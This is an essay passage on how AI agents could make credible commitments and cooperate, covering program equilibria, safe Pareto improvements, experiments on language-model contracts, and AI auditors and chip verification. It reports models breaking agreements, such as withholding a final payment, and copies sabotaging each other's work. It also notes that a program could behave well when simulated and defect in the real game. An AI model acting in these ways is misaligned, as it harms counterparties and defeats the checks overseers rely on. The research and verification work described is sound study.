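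FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn it a payoff of 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against a program that always cooperates.

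These programs can behave in surprising ways. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of it with enough time to search will defect against each other, even though it sounds more trusting than FairBot. The reasoning is the same as before, with "defect" in place of "cooperate". Each copy looks for a proof that the other will defect, and Löb's theorem guarantees that there is one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) used a computer-checked proof to settle the open problem of what happens when this program meets a FairBot with a limited search. Experts needed years to predict how two programs of a few lines each would interact, so companies should probably be careful about relying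 on their intuitions about larger ones.

Another repair is to run the other program and see what it does. The simplest version never finishes, because A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixes this with a program that cooperates without simulating with some small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations lasts about 20 steps on average before one of them cooperates without simulating. Every earlier program in the chain then copies that choice, so both firms cooperate. A firm that always defects against this program gets 3 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.1, well below the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation.

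Simulation-based programs can also cooperate with proof-based ones, according to Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), so firms would not all need to use the same method.

Simulation is harder in larger groups. With three players, each program has to simulate two others, and each of those simulates two more, so the simulations multiply faster than random stopping can end them. It can also be unclear whom to punish, since a simulated player may be defecting only because it saw the third player defect. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves both problems by giving all the programs access to the same stream of random numbers, so that they stop at the same depth. The paper also proves that without this shared randomness, simulation cannot support every outcome that exact matching can.

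### From a few lines of code to an AI agent

A firm using an AI agent in this way would have to convince its rival that the program it shows them is the one making its decisions. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) names this as an obstacle to putting the theory into practice. A trusted execution environment, the sealed part of a chip that a mediator might run in, could prove to firm B which scheduling program firm A is running, but not whether A's dispatcher is telling drivers to ignore the schedule.

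The rival must also be able to predict the agent's behavior from what it can see. This is easy for Tennenholtz's one-line program but very hard for a large neural network. Cooper and colleagues think it may be impossible to prove much about such a network's output, and they prefer simulation partly because it works on programs that nobody understands. But a program that can tell when it is being simulated could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. The designs above work because the simulated copies can't tell the difference, which may be hard to arrange for an AI agent whose real work involves live prices, customers and today's news.

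Even partial access may be useful. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only partial information about each other, as when a company can question a rival's model but not inspect its internals. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation.

### Showing a secret only to someone who has promised not to use it

Showing code to a rival may also give away things the owner wants to hide. Stock traders, for example, do not usually reveal how their trading programs work.

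Di Giovanni and Clifton illustrate the problem with two countries that are close to war over a territory. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. To add some numbers, suppose that country 2 would have a 70% chance of winning if strong and 30% if weak, and that each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the territory by fighting. A weak country 2 would then accept a 20% share, while a strong one would hold out for 60%. If country 1 thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that the army is strong, it does better on average by offering 20% and risking a war than by offering 60%. If the army turns out to be strong, they fight, although giving country 2 a 70% share would have left each side better off by the equivalent of 10% of the territory.

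Country 2 could prevent this by inviting inspectors to see its army. But the inspectors would also learn where its weak point is, which would allow country 1 to make a sneak attack. A strong country 2 may therefore keep the inspectors out and fight.

The solution is for country 2 to commit to revealing its information only if country 1 commits to a peaceful split and no sneak attack. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that, with conditional commitments like this, any efficient outcome can be reached in equilibrium if it gives each party at least what it could expect if the others punished it. Their result covers the cases in which Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that ordinary bargaining must lose some worthwhile trades.

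It gets around their theorem by assuming that parties can withhold information but cannot fake it. This is plausible for the size of an army, which inspectors can count, but less so for the most a buyer would pay for a house. A seller could inspect the buyer's AI delegate and read the limit in its instructions, but the buyer, expecting this, may have given the delegate a false limit.

Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents might send copies of themselves into a secure box, where the copies could read each other's full code. The copies would report back only the resulting decisions and any information both sides had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. Di Giovanni and Clifton describe their theory as an idealized standard and say that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions are as transparent as it requires.

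### Deposits and disputes

Some commitment devices already work without this mutual reading. A *smart contract* is a program that runs on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together so that no single owner can alter it. The contract can hold money and release it when certain conditions are met. If the trucking firms put their deposits into one, neither could later persuade a friendly escrow agent to give the money back.

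Sun, Crapis and colleagues write in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that similar cryptographic devices already coordinate software agents where millions to billions of dollars are at stake. The use of these devices has also shown what can go wrong. For example, whoever orders the transactions on a blockchain may see a large purchase coming, buy first, and sell after the purchase raises the price. Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should use cases like this to test whether proposed methods of AI cooperation would work against opponents with money to gain.

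A smart contract can transfer a deposit reliably, but it can't measure how long a driver was at the wheel. Many promises are also too vague to write as code. If a haulier promises to take "reasonable care" of a piano and it arrives out of tune, someone has to decide whether the promise was broken. When the damage is $2,000 and arbitration costs $10,000, the promise is practically unenforceable, and a cautious customer may not make the deal.

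Forethought has sketched a cheap arbitration service for these cases. The parties would add a standard contract clause that sends disputes to a neutral AI adjudicator. Each side would give it evidence through a private channel, and it would investigate further where their accounts conflicted. It could release money from escrow or impose a penalty by itself. The parties could appeal to a human, though Forethought expects appeals to be rare. Auditors would check a sample of decisions.

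Forethought thinks current language models can already do basic versions of several of these steps, but it lists difficult technical problems and suggests starting with less demanding uses. Scale is another risk, because a biased model that handles most of an industry's disputes could favor the same kind of party every time, while a biased human arbitrator affects a limited number of cases. People who learned which arguments influenced the model's rulings could also write their contracts to take advantage of this.

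### Threats and the advantage of going first

Anything that makes a promise credible can also make a threat credible. Normally, the target has some reason to doubt a threat that would hurt the person carrying it out, but a commitment device removes that doubt. It also gives an advantage to whoever commits first. If firm B shows firm A a fixed program that cheats 40% of the time when A cooperates and always cheats otherwise, A does best to cooperate and accept an expected payoff of 1.2.

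The layoff example has the same weakness. The matching programs made firms worse off if they stayed out of the pact, but the seventh firm could visibly commit to staying out before the others submit anything. The other six would still do better with a smaller pact than with none, so they would probably form one, and the seventh firm would profit most. All seven firms have the same reason to commit first, and the pact gets smaller each time one succeeds.

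If two parties do this at once, both may lose. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Neither can immediately verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before they discover that the shares add up to 120%. An AI that promises to back down in a clash invites the other to demand more, so each may prefer a commitment it can't revoke.

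Clever conditional programs do not necessarily avoid this. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants that must agree on one of three meeting times. The first principal values slot 1 at 3 and the other slots at 1. The second values slot 2 at 3 and the others at 1. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Suppose each principal thinks the other has probably sent a flexible assistant, which asks for its favorite slot but yields to an assistant that will never yield. The best reply to a flexible assistant is one that always insists on its principal's favorite slot, so both principals send that kind and the meeting doesn't happen.

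### Making a clash less costly

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever strategies they started with. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, for people who let representatives negotiate for them. They looked for changes to the representatives' instructions that were certain to help everyone, without anyone having to guess how the representatives would play.

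One way to do this is *renegotiation*. Each assistant keeps its default program but adds a clause that chooses slot 3 if the defaults clash and the other assistant has a matching clause. Both principals then get 1 instead of 0. Neither has lowered their original demand, so in principle neither has given up any bargaining power.

The countries in the war example could similarly hold a lottery for the territory if their talks failed. The lottery would have the same odds as the war, 30% to 70%, and each country would save the cost of fighting. They would have to agree on the odds, so country 2 would still need a safe way to prove how strong its army is.

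Threats call for a slightly different approach, called *surrogate goals*. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed it in 2016 and the writer Tobias Baumann later named it. Suppose a gang extorts money from a firm by threatening to burn down its warehouse. The firm hands the decision to an AI delegate that gives very slightly higher priority to protecting a worthless shed than to protecting the warehouse. The gang's best option is now to threaten the shed. The delegate pays about as often as the firm would have, but when it refuses, the gang burns the shed instead of the warehouse.

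DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, every party prefers to be open to renegotiation, and that each then gets at least its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. In the scheduling example that payoff is 1, which is what a principal would get by giving in completely. The result limits the damage from a clash but doesn't help anyone reach a better or fairer deal, and they also show that renegotiation can't guarantee more.

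The Center on Long-Term Risk still treats several of the assumptions as unsettled in its research agenda on the subject. One is that the parties commit without first seeing each other's commitments. This assumption rules out a race to commit first, which is a large part of the original worry. The Center's unpublished work suggests that the main argument may hold without the assumption, but the Center has not finished checking.

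Another assumption is that if A is willing to accept a fallback, it does not expect B to respond by demanding more. The usual defense is that A offers the fallback only if B has not raised its demands, so B would gain nothing by raising them. But B may know only that A uses safe Pareto improvements, not the details of A's program, and may push harder against everyone who uses them. The Center adds that one of the published programs offers its fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation and needs fixing.

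Each party must also be able to verify what the other's program would have done in situations that never arose. Otherwise A cannot tell whether B would have asked for less if A had refused to renegotiate. A's original demand could also rise, since a failed negotiation now does less harm, just as a driver with good insurance may take more risks.

Surrogate goals might avoid the need to check so many hypothetical cases, because B could simply verify that A had changed its delegate's goals. However, the Center thinks they arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An AI developer could accidentally rule out surrogate goals by forbidding its system from ever changing its goals, which would otherwise be a sensible precaution.

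## Experiments on agreements between language models

Language models are too large for a rival to read and predict, unlike the short programs in Tennenholtz's theory, so researchers have begun to test whether more familiar arrangements, such as repeated dealings and enforceable contracts, can get the models to cooperate.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several of these arrangements using six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each model to maximize its own points in four games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the two trucking firms. In another, three players each decide whether to put one unit into a common pot, which grows by half and is shared equally, so each unit contributed returns only half a unit to the contributor. In a third,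 an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the proceeds.

The fourth is a small race to the bottom. Two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If they name the same price, each earns that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus $2, and the other earns that price minus $2. Two sellers at $5 earn $5 each, but one who drops to $4 earns $6. The same incentive applies at $4 and $3, so both end up at $2.

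Tewolde and colleagues tested each game alone and with four kinds of mechanism added:

- Under repetition, the same players meet again and can see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
- Under reputation, players get new partners each round and see the partner's record. A fuller version also shows how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, and so on.
- Under mediation, players can let a mediator choose for them. Its rule is public and depends on who else has delegated.
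- Under contract, players can agree to pay each other points depending on what they do.

The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, they all voted, and they played the game with the winning proposal.

### What the theorem promises

Tewolde and colleagues proved that these mechanisms can sustain cooperation even among players who care only about their own points. Suppose the original game has an equilibrium, such as both trucking firms defecting, and another combination of actions would give every player a higher payoff. With mediation or contracts, the new game has an equilibrium in which every player gets that higher payoff. The same holds for repetition and the fuller reputation system, as long as play is likely enough to continue.

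The equilibrium is *subgame perfect*, meaning each player's plan remains their best at every later stage, even after somebody has cheated. This rules out threats that a player wouldn't want to carry out. For the simpler reputation system, the proof establishes only an ordinary equilibrium, in which nobody gains by switching plans at the start. If players see only a partner's own record, they can't tell someone who punished a cheater from someone who cheated.

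In the case of repetition, suppose that both trucking firms cooperate until one defects, and then defect forever. After each round there is an 80% chance of another, as in the experiment. A firm that keeps cooperating expects

2 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.8² × 2 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10.

If it cheats now, it gets 3 in this round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + 4 = 7. Cooperation is better whenever the chance of another round is at least one half.

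A contract can work in a single round. It has the same effect as a court fining a trucking firm for cheating, except that the cheater pays its partner instead of the court.

However, the theorem shows only that a good equilibrium exists. If each firm expects the other to reject every contract and defect, neither can do better by acting differently. Repeating the game has the same problem, since the best reply to a firm that always defects is to always defect. The players still have to reach the good equilibrium, and the experiments tested whether language models do.

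### How the models scored

The table gives the average score on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a selection test.

| Mechanism | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | – |
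| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no mechanism, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost all the time. Earlier studies had attributed this to training models to reason, but here the models without reasoning defected too.

The selection test simulates users switching to whichever model earns the most. All six models start with equal shares of the population, and their earnings come from the scores in their match-ups. At each of 1,000 steps, models that earn more than the others gain a larger share. Without a mechanism, this drove out the more cooperative models and everyone's payoffs fell, as in Alexander's story about Moloch. The models that cooperated badly were driven out instead when the test included repetition, mediation or contracts. Tewolde and colleagues did not run the test for reputation because partners change too often under that mechanism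 to score one model against another.

Much of the improvement came from weaker models losing their share, so the near-perfect scores do not mean that any model learned to cooperate. Under mediation, the four strongest models averaged between 0.76 and 0.87, while GPT-4o averaged only 0.24, partly because it often failed to delegate to the mediator that had won the vote. Still, competition among AI agents may favor cooperation if the right mechanism is already in place.

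Contracts did best on average, but they did not benefit all models equally. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if all players had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. This is possible because contracts move points from one player to another. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games.

Reputation was the clearest disappointment. Models punished partners who had just defected, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with those who had no record. Giving the models more history made things slightly worse. If this carries over to markets, a public record of good behavior may not be enough to make AI agents trust each other. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave agents a single number for how similar their co-player was to them and found that this can induce cooperation.

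### A contract in code and a contract in words

CoopEval's contracts attach payments to a few fixed actions. Most real contracts cover a series of steps, and one side often has to help first and wait for its reward. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces a board game called CT-Bench to study such contracts.

Two players, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board of colored squares. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of its color, and Red starts with no blue chips and Blue with no red ones. Players score only if they reach the goal, which earns 20 points plus 5 for each leftover chip. They can promise to use their own chips for each other's later moves, but they can break those promises. Each of the six models tested played against a copy of itself. Without contracts, the models failed to keep 32% of their promises on average,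 from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the first move:

- A coded tile contract lists particular squares and who will pay for them. Software transfers the chips automatically, and a player who has run out of the promised chips scores zero.
- A natural-language contract covers the same sort of terms, but the players' conversation serves as the contract. Another model reads it at every turn and decides whether the agreement covers the move.
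- A coded points contract promises the other player a share of the 20 points for reaching the goal.

The coded tile contract raised the players' joint score from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum. The points contract barely changed it (0.78), and the natural-language contract lowered it slightly (0.75). Writing a contract in code was not enough by itself; the useful contract also guaranteed the specific help each player needed. The tile contract made less difference in a version of the game where players could swap chips on the spot, raising the score from 0.81 to 0.84, probably because they had less need to rely on promises.

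On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a coded tile contract and 46% with a natural-language one. The model that interpreted the conversations made only 3 errors in 1,155 approved moves, so misinterpretation probably doesn't explain the lower rate with natural-language contracts. The two kinds of contract were also about equally generous, each covering around 2.6 squares per game.

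The players needed four chips from each other in total, so they usually had to make further deals after signing. They made half as many of these deals with natural-language contracts. Models cited the existing contract in 94% of their refusals to trade, compared with 74% under the coded version. Wyse and colleagues think the models relied too heavily on the agreement, but it may just be easier to see what is missing from a list of squares.

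### Who gained on unequal boards

On half of the boards, only Red could reach the goal alone. Coded tile contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% but did not significantly change Red's. In about half of these games, the contract gave both sides the same number of squares, although Blue needed the deal far more.

This was good for Blue, but it's unclear why Red should want such a contract. No game on these boards left both players better off than if they had never interacted when there were no contracts, and only 6% did with coded tile contracts. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models may have missed chances to negotiate better terms and settled for an even split.

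If so, more capable models might share less. In a separate test of the points contract with GPT-4.1, Red gained a net 12.9 points when the players could see each other's positions and 5.1 when they could not. Red could demand more points for its help when it knew how badly Blue needed it.

### When nobody enforces the deal

CoopEval enforced its contracts perfectly. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026) removed the enforcement and used the newer models Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Models acting as a customer and a caterer agreed on deliveries and payments, then carried out the contract over eleven weeks in which ingredient prices could change and food could spoil.

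The models reached agreement in 98% of negotiations. The contracts were fairly efficient when conditions were predictable, but in one of the most uncertain settings, only three of the nine model pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. The models rarely included terms for what should happen if a delivery fell short unless prompted, and adding those terms did little to make the contracts more reliable.

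Sajja and colleagues tested whether the models would keep a contract by pairing them with simple programs that honored it as long as the other side did. The models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. It ended up about 6% better off than a customer that complied. The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so incompetence is not the main explanation.

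Telling the models not to break the contract, or that they would deal with the same partner again, reduced the rate to between 3% and 13%. This is encouraging for a principal who wants an honest delegate, but the other party would still need a way to know which instructions the delegate had received.

People often rely on a sense of fairness when a contract leaves them exposed, but AI delegates may not. In *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play a supplier and a buyer. The supplier can spend $8,000 to adapt a machine, which raises the machine's value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The buyer can see whether the supplier has done the work, but no court can verify it, so the contract can't make the price depend on it.

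One solution is to give the buyer an option to purchase the machine for $15,000 and forbid any other sale. The buyer will use the option only if the machine is worth more than that, so the supplier does the work and makes $7,000. If the buyer can let the option lapse and name a new price, the supplier is no longer protected, because by then it has spent the money and will accept almost anything.

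The AI suppliers adapted the machine in all 288 games with the strict option and in none of the 288 with the renegotiable one, where the two sides together missed a gain of $4,000 each time. Human suppliers in an earlier laboratory study made the investment 67% of the time under the renegotiable option. The models' behavior barely changed when Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to maximize profit. The games were all single deals between sales and purchasing agents, so the result may not extend to agents with broader goals or a continuing relationship, but it suggests that AI delegates could need stricter contracts than the people they replace.

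Newer models are sometimes more cooperative than older ones. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same software in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed, and they began to sabotage each other's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while in most runs with two older models the conflict ended by force or did not end. But the conflict came from contradictory instructions, which a human could resolve once the agents had noticed the problem. Anthropic's agents did much worse in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Although they could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment.

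### The price of a mechanism, and who runs it

CoopEval's contracts and mediators also cost nothing to use. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that comparisons of mechanisms largely ignore such costs, and even the effort of signing a contract can matter.

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) set up a market in which 18 agents, all running an older DeepSeek model, bartered three goods for 200 rounds while the experimenters gradually added cheats. Compared with communication alone, mediation raised the honest agents' total gains by 29%, while contracts lowered them by 7%. Agents had to propose, review and sign each contract, and many refused because of the penalty clause. They completed 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk. Ng and Shen ran each condition once,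 so the exact ranking may not replicate, but a contract that works well in a single game could be too cumbersome for thousands of small exchanges.

Mediation depends on an honest mediator, which both CoopEval and this market supplied. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested what happens without one. They put Grok agents from three organizations in a simulated town, where one organization ran the system that blocked crimes and judged complaints. When that organization was honest, there were no crimes. When it cheated, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against others. The other agents neither retaliated nor tried to remove the cheats. A shared record that each organization checked for itself prevented both the crimes and the false convictions in all ten runs. Hyland-Wood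 and colleagues designed parts of the record system they were testing, and the agents had no way to attack it.

### Payoffs that the agents already know

CoopEval's games have at most three players and CT-Bench's have two, so they provide little evidence about a pact among a thousand fish farms. The models they tested are also well behind the best of late 2026. Later experiments partly address these limits, and a few include people. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people contributed to a common pot with scripted bots, and gave almost as much when the experimenters called the bots AI as when they called them human.

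A more basic limitation is that both studies gave the models the point value of each outcome in advance, so neither tests whether agents can agree about something that is hard to measure. Two schools could use a CoopEval contract to limit exam drilling if they knew how many points a pupil's lasting understanding was worth and how many each hour of drilling took away, but schools don't have those numbers.

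The customer in the experiment by Sajja and colleagues didn't know how many meals would arrive, but knew exactly what each dish was worth. That is uncertainty about the future, which is a different problem from judging quality. Yao and colleagues came closer to testing judgments of quality by making the supplier's work impossible to prove in court, but their buyer still knew that the machine was worth $22,000.

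Some experiments require the AI to find out what people want. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) places a confidential model between two parties, and the model has to work out each side's interests from a short conversation. Anthropic's Project Deal relied on only brief interviews, and people's own judgments of the results did not always match the prices. Of the 28 participants who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in the other, 11 preferred the weaker model's set of purchases and sales.

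## Monitoring: how AI could check that an agreement is kept

The fine that kept the two trucking firms honest works only if the court finds out about the cheating. If the court catches half of all cheating, a fine of 1.5 units costs a firm that cheats only 0.75 units on average. The firm gains 1 unit by cheating, so cheating is profitable again.

A party that cares only about its own payoff will keep an agreement when

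gain from cheating ≤ chance of detection × penalty.

Suppose a firm would gain 10 by cheating and lose 40 if its partners found out. To deter cheating, the chance of detection has to be at least 10/40, or 25%. If the partners can also take back the 10 when they find out, a 20% chance is enough, because the firm keeps its gain only if it isn't caught.

Inspectors can have a 25% chance of catching a firm while checking far less than a quarter of what it does. Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a party cheating in secret has to get past every random check, because a single successful one exposes it. If the firm must break the rules on 29 different days to gain its 10 units, and inspectors have a 1% chance of checking any given day, the chance that they catch it at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁹, or about 25%.

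No amount of checking is enough if the gain from cheating exceeds the penalty. With a gain of 1,000 and a penalty of 40, the required chance of detection is 2,500%, so a party would cheat even if it were certain to be caught. A country that expects the leader in AI to dominate permanently may see its choice this way, and its rivals may be unable to punish it once it has won. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) accepts that such a race may offer no basis for restraint. The country that is behind might welcome monitoring, but the leader would have little reason to agree to it.

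Early detection can help because it may stop the cheat from winning. If a cheat who is discovered loses both the 1,000 and the 40, the required chance of detection is 1,000/1,040, or about 96%, which is demanding but possible. Discovering a banned AI model after its developer has trained and copied it is too late to prevent the win.

False alarms make deterrence harder. Suppose a party gains 10 by cheating, the penalty is 40, and inspectors wrongly punish an honest party 10% of the time. To deter cheating, they have to catch 35% of cheats, instead of the 25% needed without false alarms. Doubling the penalty to 80 would lower this to 22.5%, but an honest party's average loss would rise from 4 to 8, and it might prefer not to sign.

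Cankaya expects a monitoring system for AI data centers to screen millions of computing jobs a day. At three million jobs a day, a rate of one false alarm per million would produce more than a thousand false alarms a year. If the countries treated each one as a deliberate violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but if they routinely dismissed alarms as malfunctions, a country that cheated would have a ready excuse. Cankaya wants them to agree beforehand on how to investigate an alarm, with more disclosure at each stage, until they can tell whether error or malice caused it.

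### An auditor that deletes what it has read

The seven firms in the layoff example could not see each other's automation, and they would be reluctant to show each other their payrolls and software plans.

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes a confidential AI auditor for situations like this. Applied to the layoff pact, it would work as follows:

1. Firm A and its rivals jointly hire the auditor and agree on its questions, such as whether A has automated more than 35% of its jobs.
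2. The auditor reads all of A's data, including payroll records and software contracts, and asks for anything important that seems to be missing.
3. It writes a report that answers the questions. The report also covers how good its access was and whether it saw any attempt to distort its conclusions.
4. A and its rivals receive the report, and the auditor's servers delete A's data.

The rivals learn whether A has kept the pact, but not which jobs it has automated or how. A human accountant could give the same answer, but would take longer and couldn't delete what they had learned about A. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) similarly compares inspectors with computer code. Both sides can examine a program line by line to confirm that it will keep and send nothing beyond the agreed result.

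Forethought considers this technology harder than some of its other proposals, because the most useful versions need to be extremely reliable. It suggests starting with easier tasks, such as confirming a company's finances to investors without showing them detailed accounts, or checking that goods are ethically sourced without naming the suppliers.

A basic prototype already exists. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes an openly available language model running inside a trusted execution environment, the sealed part of a chip that could also run a mediator. Both parties sign a plan that specifies the input data, every instruction and program to run on it, and the output. They can limit the output to a single yes or no, which caps how much the auditor could reveal even if it malfunctioned.

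The prototype also has an appeals process. If the auditor wrongly flags a firm, the firm can submit further evidence or propose another question whose answer would clear it. The auditor considers the appeal inside the sealed environment, so the other side doesn't see the evidence. A public log records successful and failed appeals. The developers argue that easy appeals let them make the auditor more sensitive, so that it misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms. This would improve deterrence without increasing the number of honest firms punished. They may be too optimistic that the process could settle almost any dispute, since an innocent firm may not have kept the record that would clear it.

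### What the parties have to trust

An AI auditor is useful only if the parties trust the model to be competent and impartial. They can examine an open model and test it on sample cases before they sign. A reader of the prototype's description suggested using five models from companies in five countries and releasing only what a majority agreed on. This would protect against a single biased model, though several models might share blind spots.

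The parties also have to trust the hardware to run the agreed program and keep the data private. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has shown with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that organizations can inspect each other's code and run it on private data that several of them supply. Harack thinks the available technology is probably good enough for commercial AI models, but warns that it was not built to withstand attacks by the United States or China.

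Cankaya has drafted a system for rival states that doesn't depend on chips that both sides trust. Devices on a data center's network cables would record a digital fingerprint of each job, a short code computed from the data that shows whether the data was later changed without revealing its contents. The other country would receive only the fingerprints. It could later choose some at random, and the data center's owner would have to put the original records into an isolated set of computers, which would check them against the fingerprints and release only the agreed answer. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors and to take weeks or months to install. The design is a working draft, and Cankaya invites engineers and policy experts to find its mistakes.

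A better model can do least about the third requirement, complete records. An auditor may correctly find no violations in the records it reads and still miss violations outside them. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes that a human auditor with broad access to a company should decide which questions to ask, set up automated checks, and return periodically to make sure they still cover the right systems. This kind of access has some precedent, since the independent evaluator METR has placed a tester inside Anthropic. In this arrangement, the AI makes frequent checks practical, but the parties still rely on a person to confirm that it is monitoring the right systems.

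### Chips, computations and dangerous models

Researchers have most closely studied agreements to limit AI development. Such an agreement might restrict inputs (the chips a country has), activities (what its data centers are running), or properties (what its models can do), which are very different things to check.

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to monitor because inspectors can count them. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), which condenses a longer paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, inspectors could begin almost immediately to visit data centers, count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras, under an arrangement like the START nuclear weapons treaty. Inspectors could also check a chip's approximate location remotely by timing signals between it and several servers, but chips would first need better protection against tampering.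 Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also favor controls on chips. AI depends on data and algorithms too, but these are harder to control because they are not physical objects.

Countries that ban large training runs need a way to tell what chips are being used for, not just count them, because most chips that run finished models can also train new ones. MIRI describes three methods. Data centers could keep logs for later audits, inspectors could repeat a sample of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust, and outside sensors could distinguish kinds of work by their power use and network traffic. Checking the logs can provide strong evidence. The sensors expose fewer secrets but are hard to make reliable against a determined opponent. AI might eventually help by classifying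 the work without passing on sensitive data.

Harack and colleagues rated several possible agreements on whether states could verify them today and whether they could after five years of serious effort.

| Example agreement | Today | After five years' effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
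| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centers run | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

States could verify compliance at data centers, but only with large investments. One possible scheme would require them to install special verification hardware in the data centers and build a separate one that both sides had verified. However, Harack and colleagues deliberately made the pessimistic assumptions that algorithms may improve rapidly, that the rules would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones, and that a treaty might need to govern even secret military uses.

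A model's properties are the hardest to check. Suppose countries agree not to build any model that could help someone make a biological weapon. An inspector has to confirm that the model under test is the one the developer actually uses, without stealing it. The test questions also have to stay confidential, because they may contain dangerous knowledge and because a pass means less if the developer has already seen them.

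Secure hardware could solve much of this, but MIRI says the science of testing models is at an early stage and that AI capabilities were still outpacing it in 2026. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes the same gap. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but if it finds nothing, the model may be harmless or the test may be poor.

Arms inspectors have usually had a more definite question to answer than AI inspectors would. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) contrasts AI with the nerve agent sarin. Sarin has no civilian use, so inspectors need only establish whether it is present. The same group of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors who find the chips still have to judge whether what is trained on them is dangerous.

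Negotiators who can't reliably measure how dangerous a model is will be tempted to use a proxy. The usual one is the amount of computation used to train the model, which MIRI calls useful but imperfect. Daley defends it for the near term because large training runs need conspicuous amounts of chips and power. However, better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same computation, and some models can do more without new training if they spend longer reasoning. Two countries could therefore keep to a computation limit, and prove it to each other, while their models became as dangerous as the ones they had meant to prevent. They could instead write a limit on the danger itself into the agreement, but it is hard to penalize violations of a term that no outsider can verify.

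### Whose inspectors?

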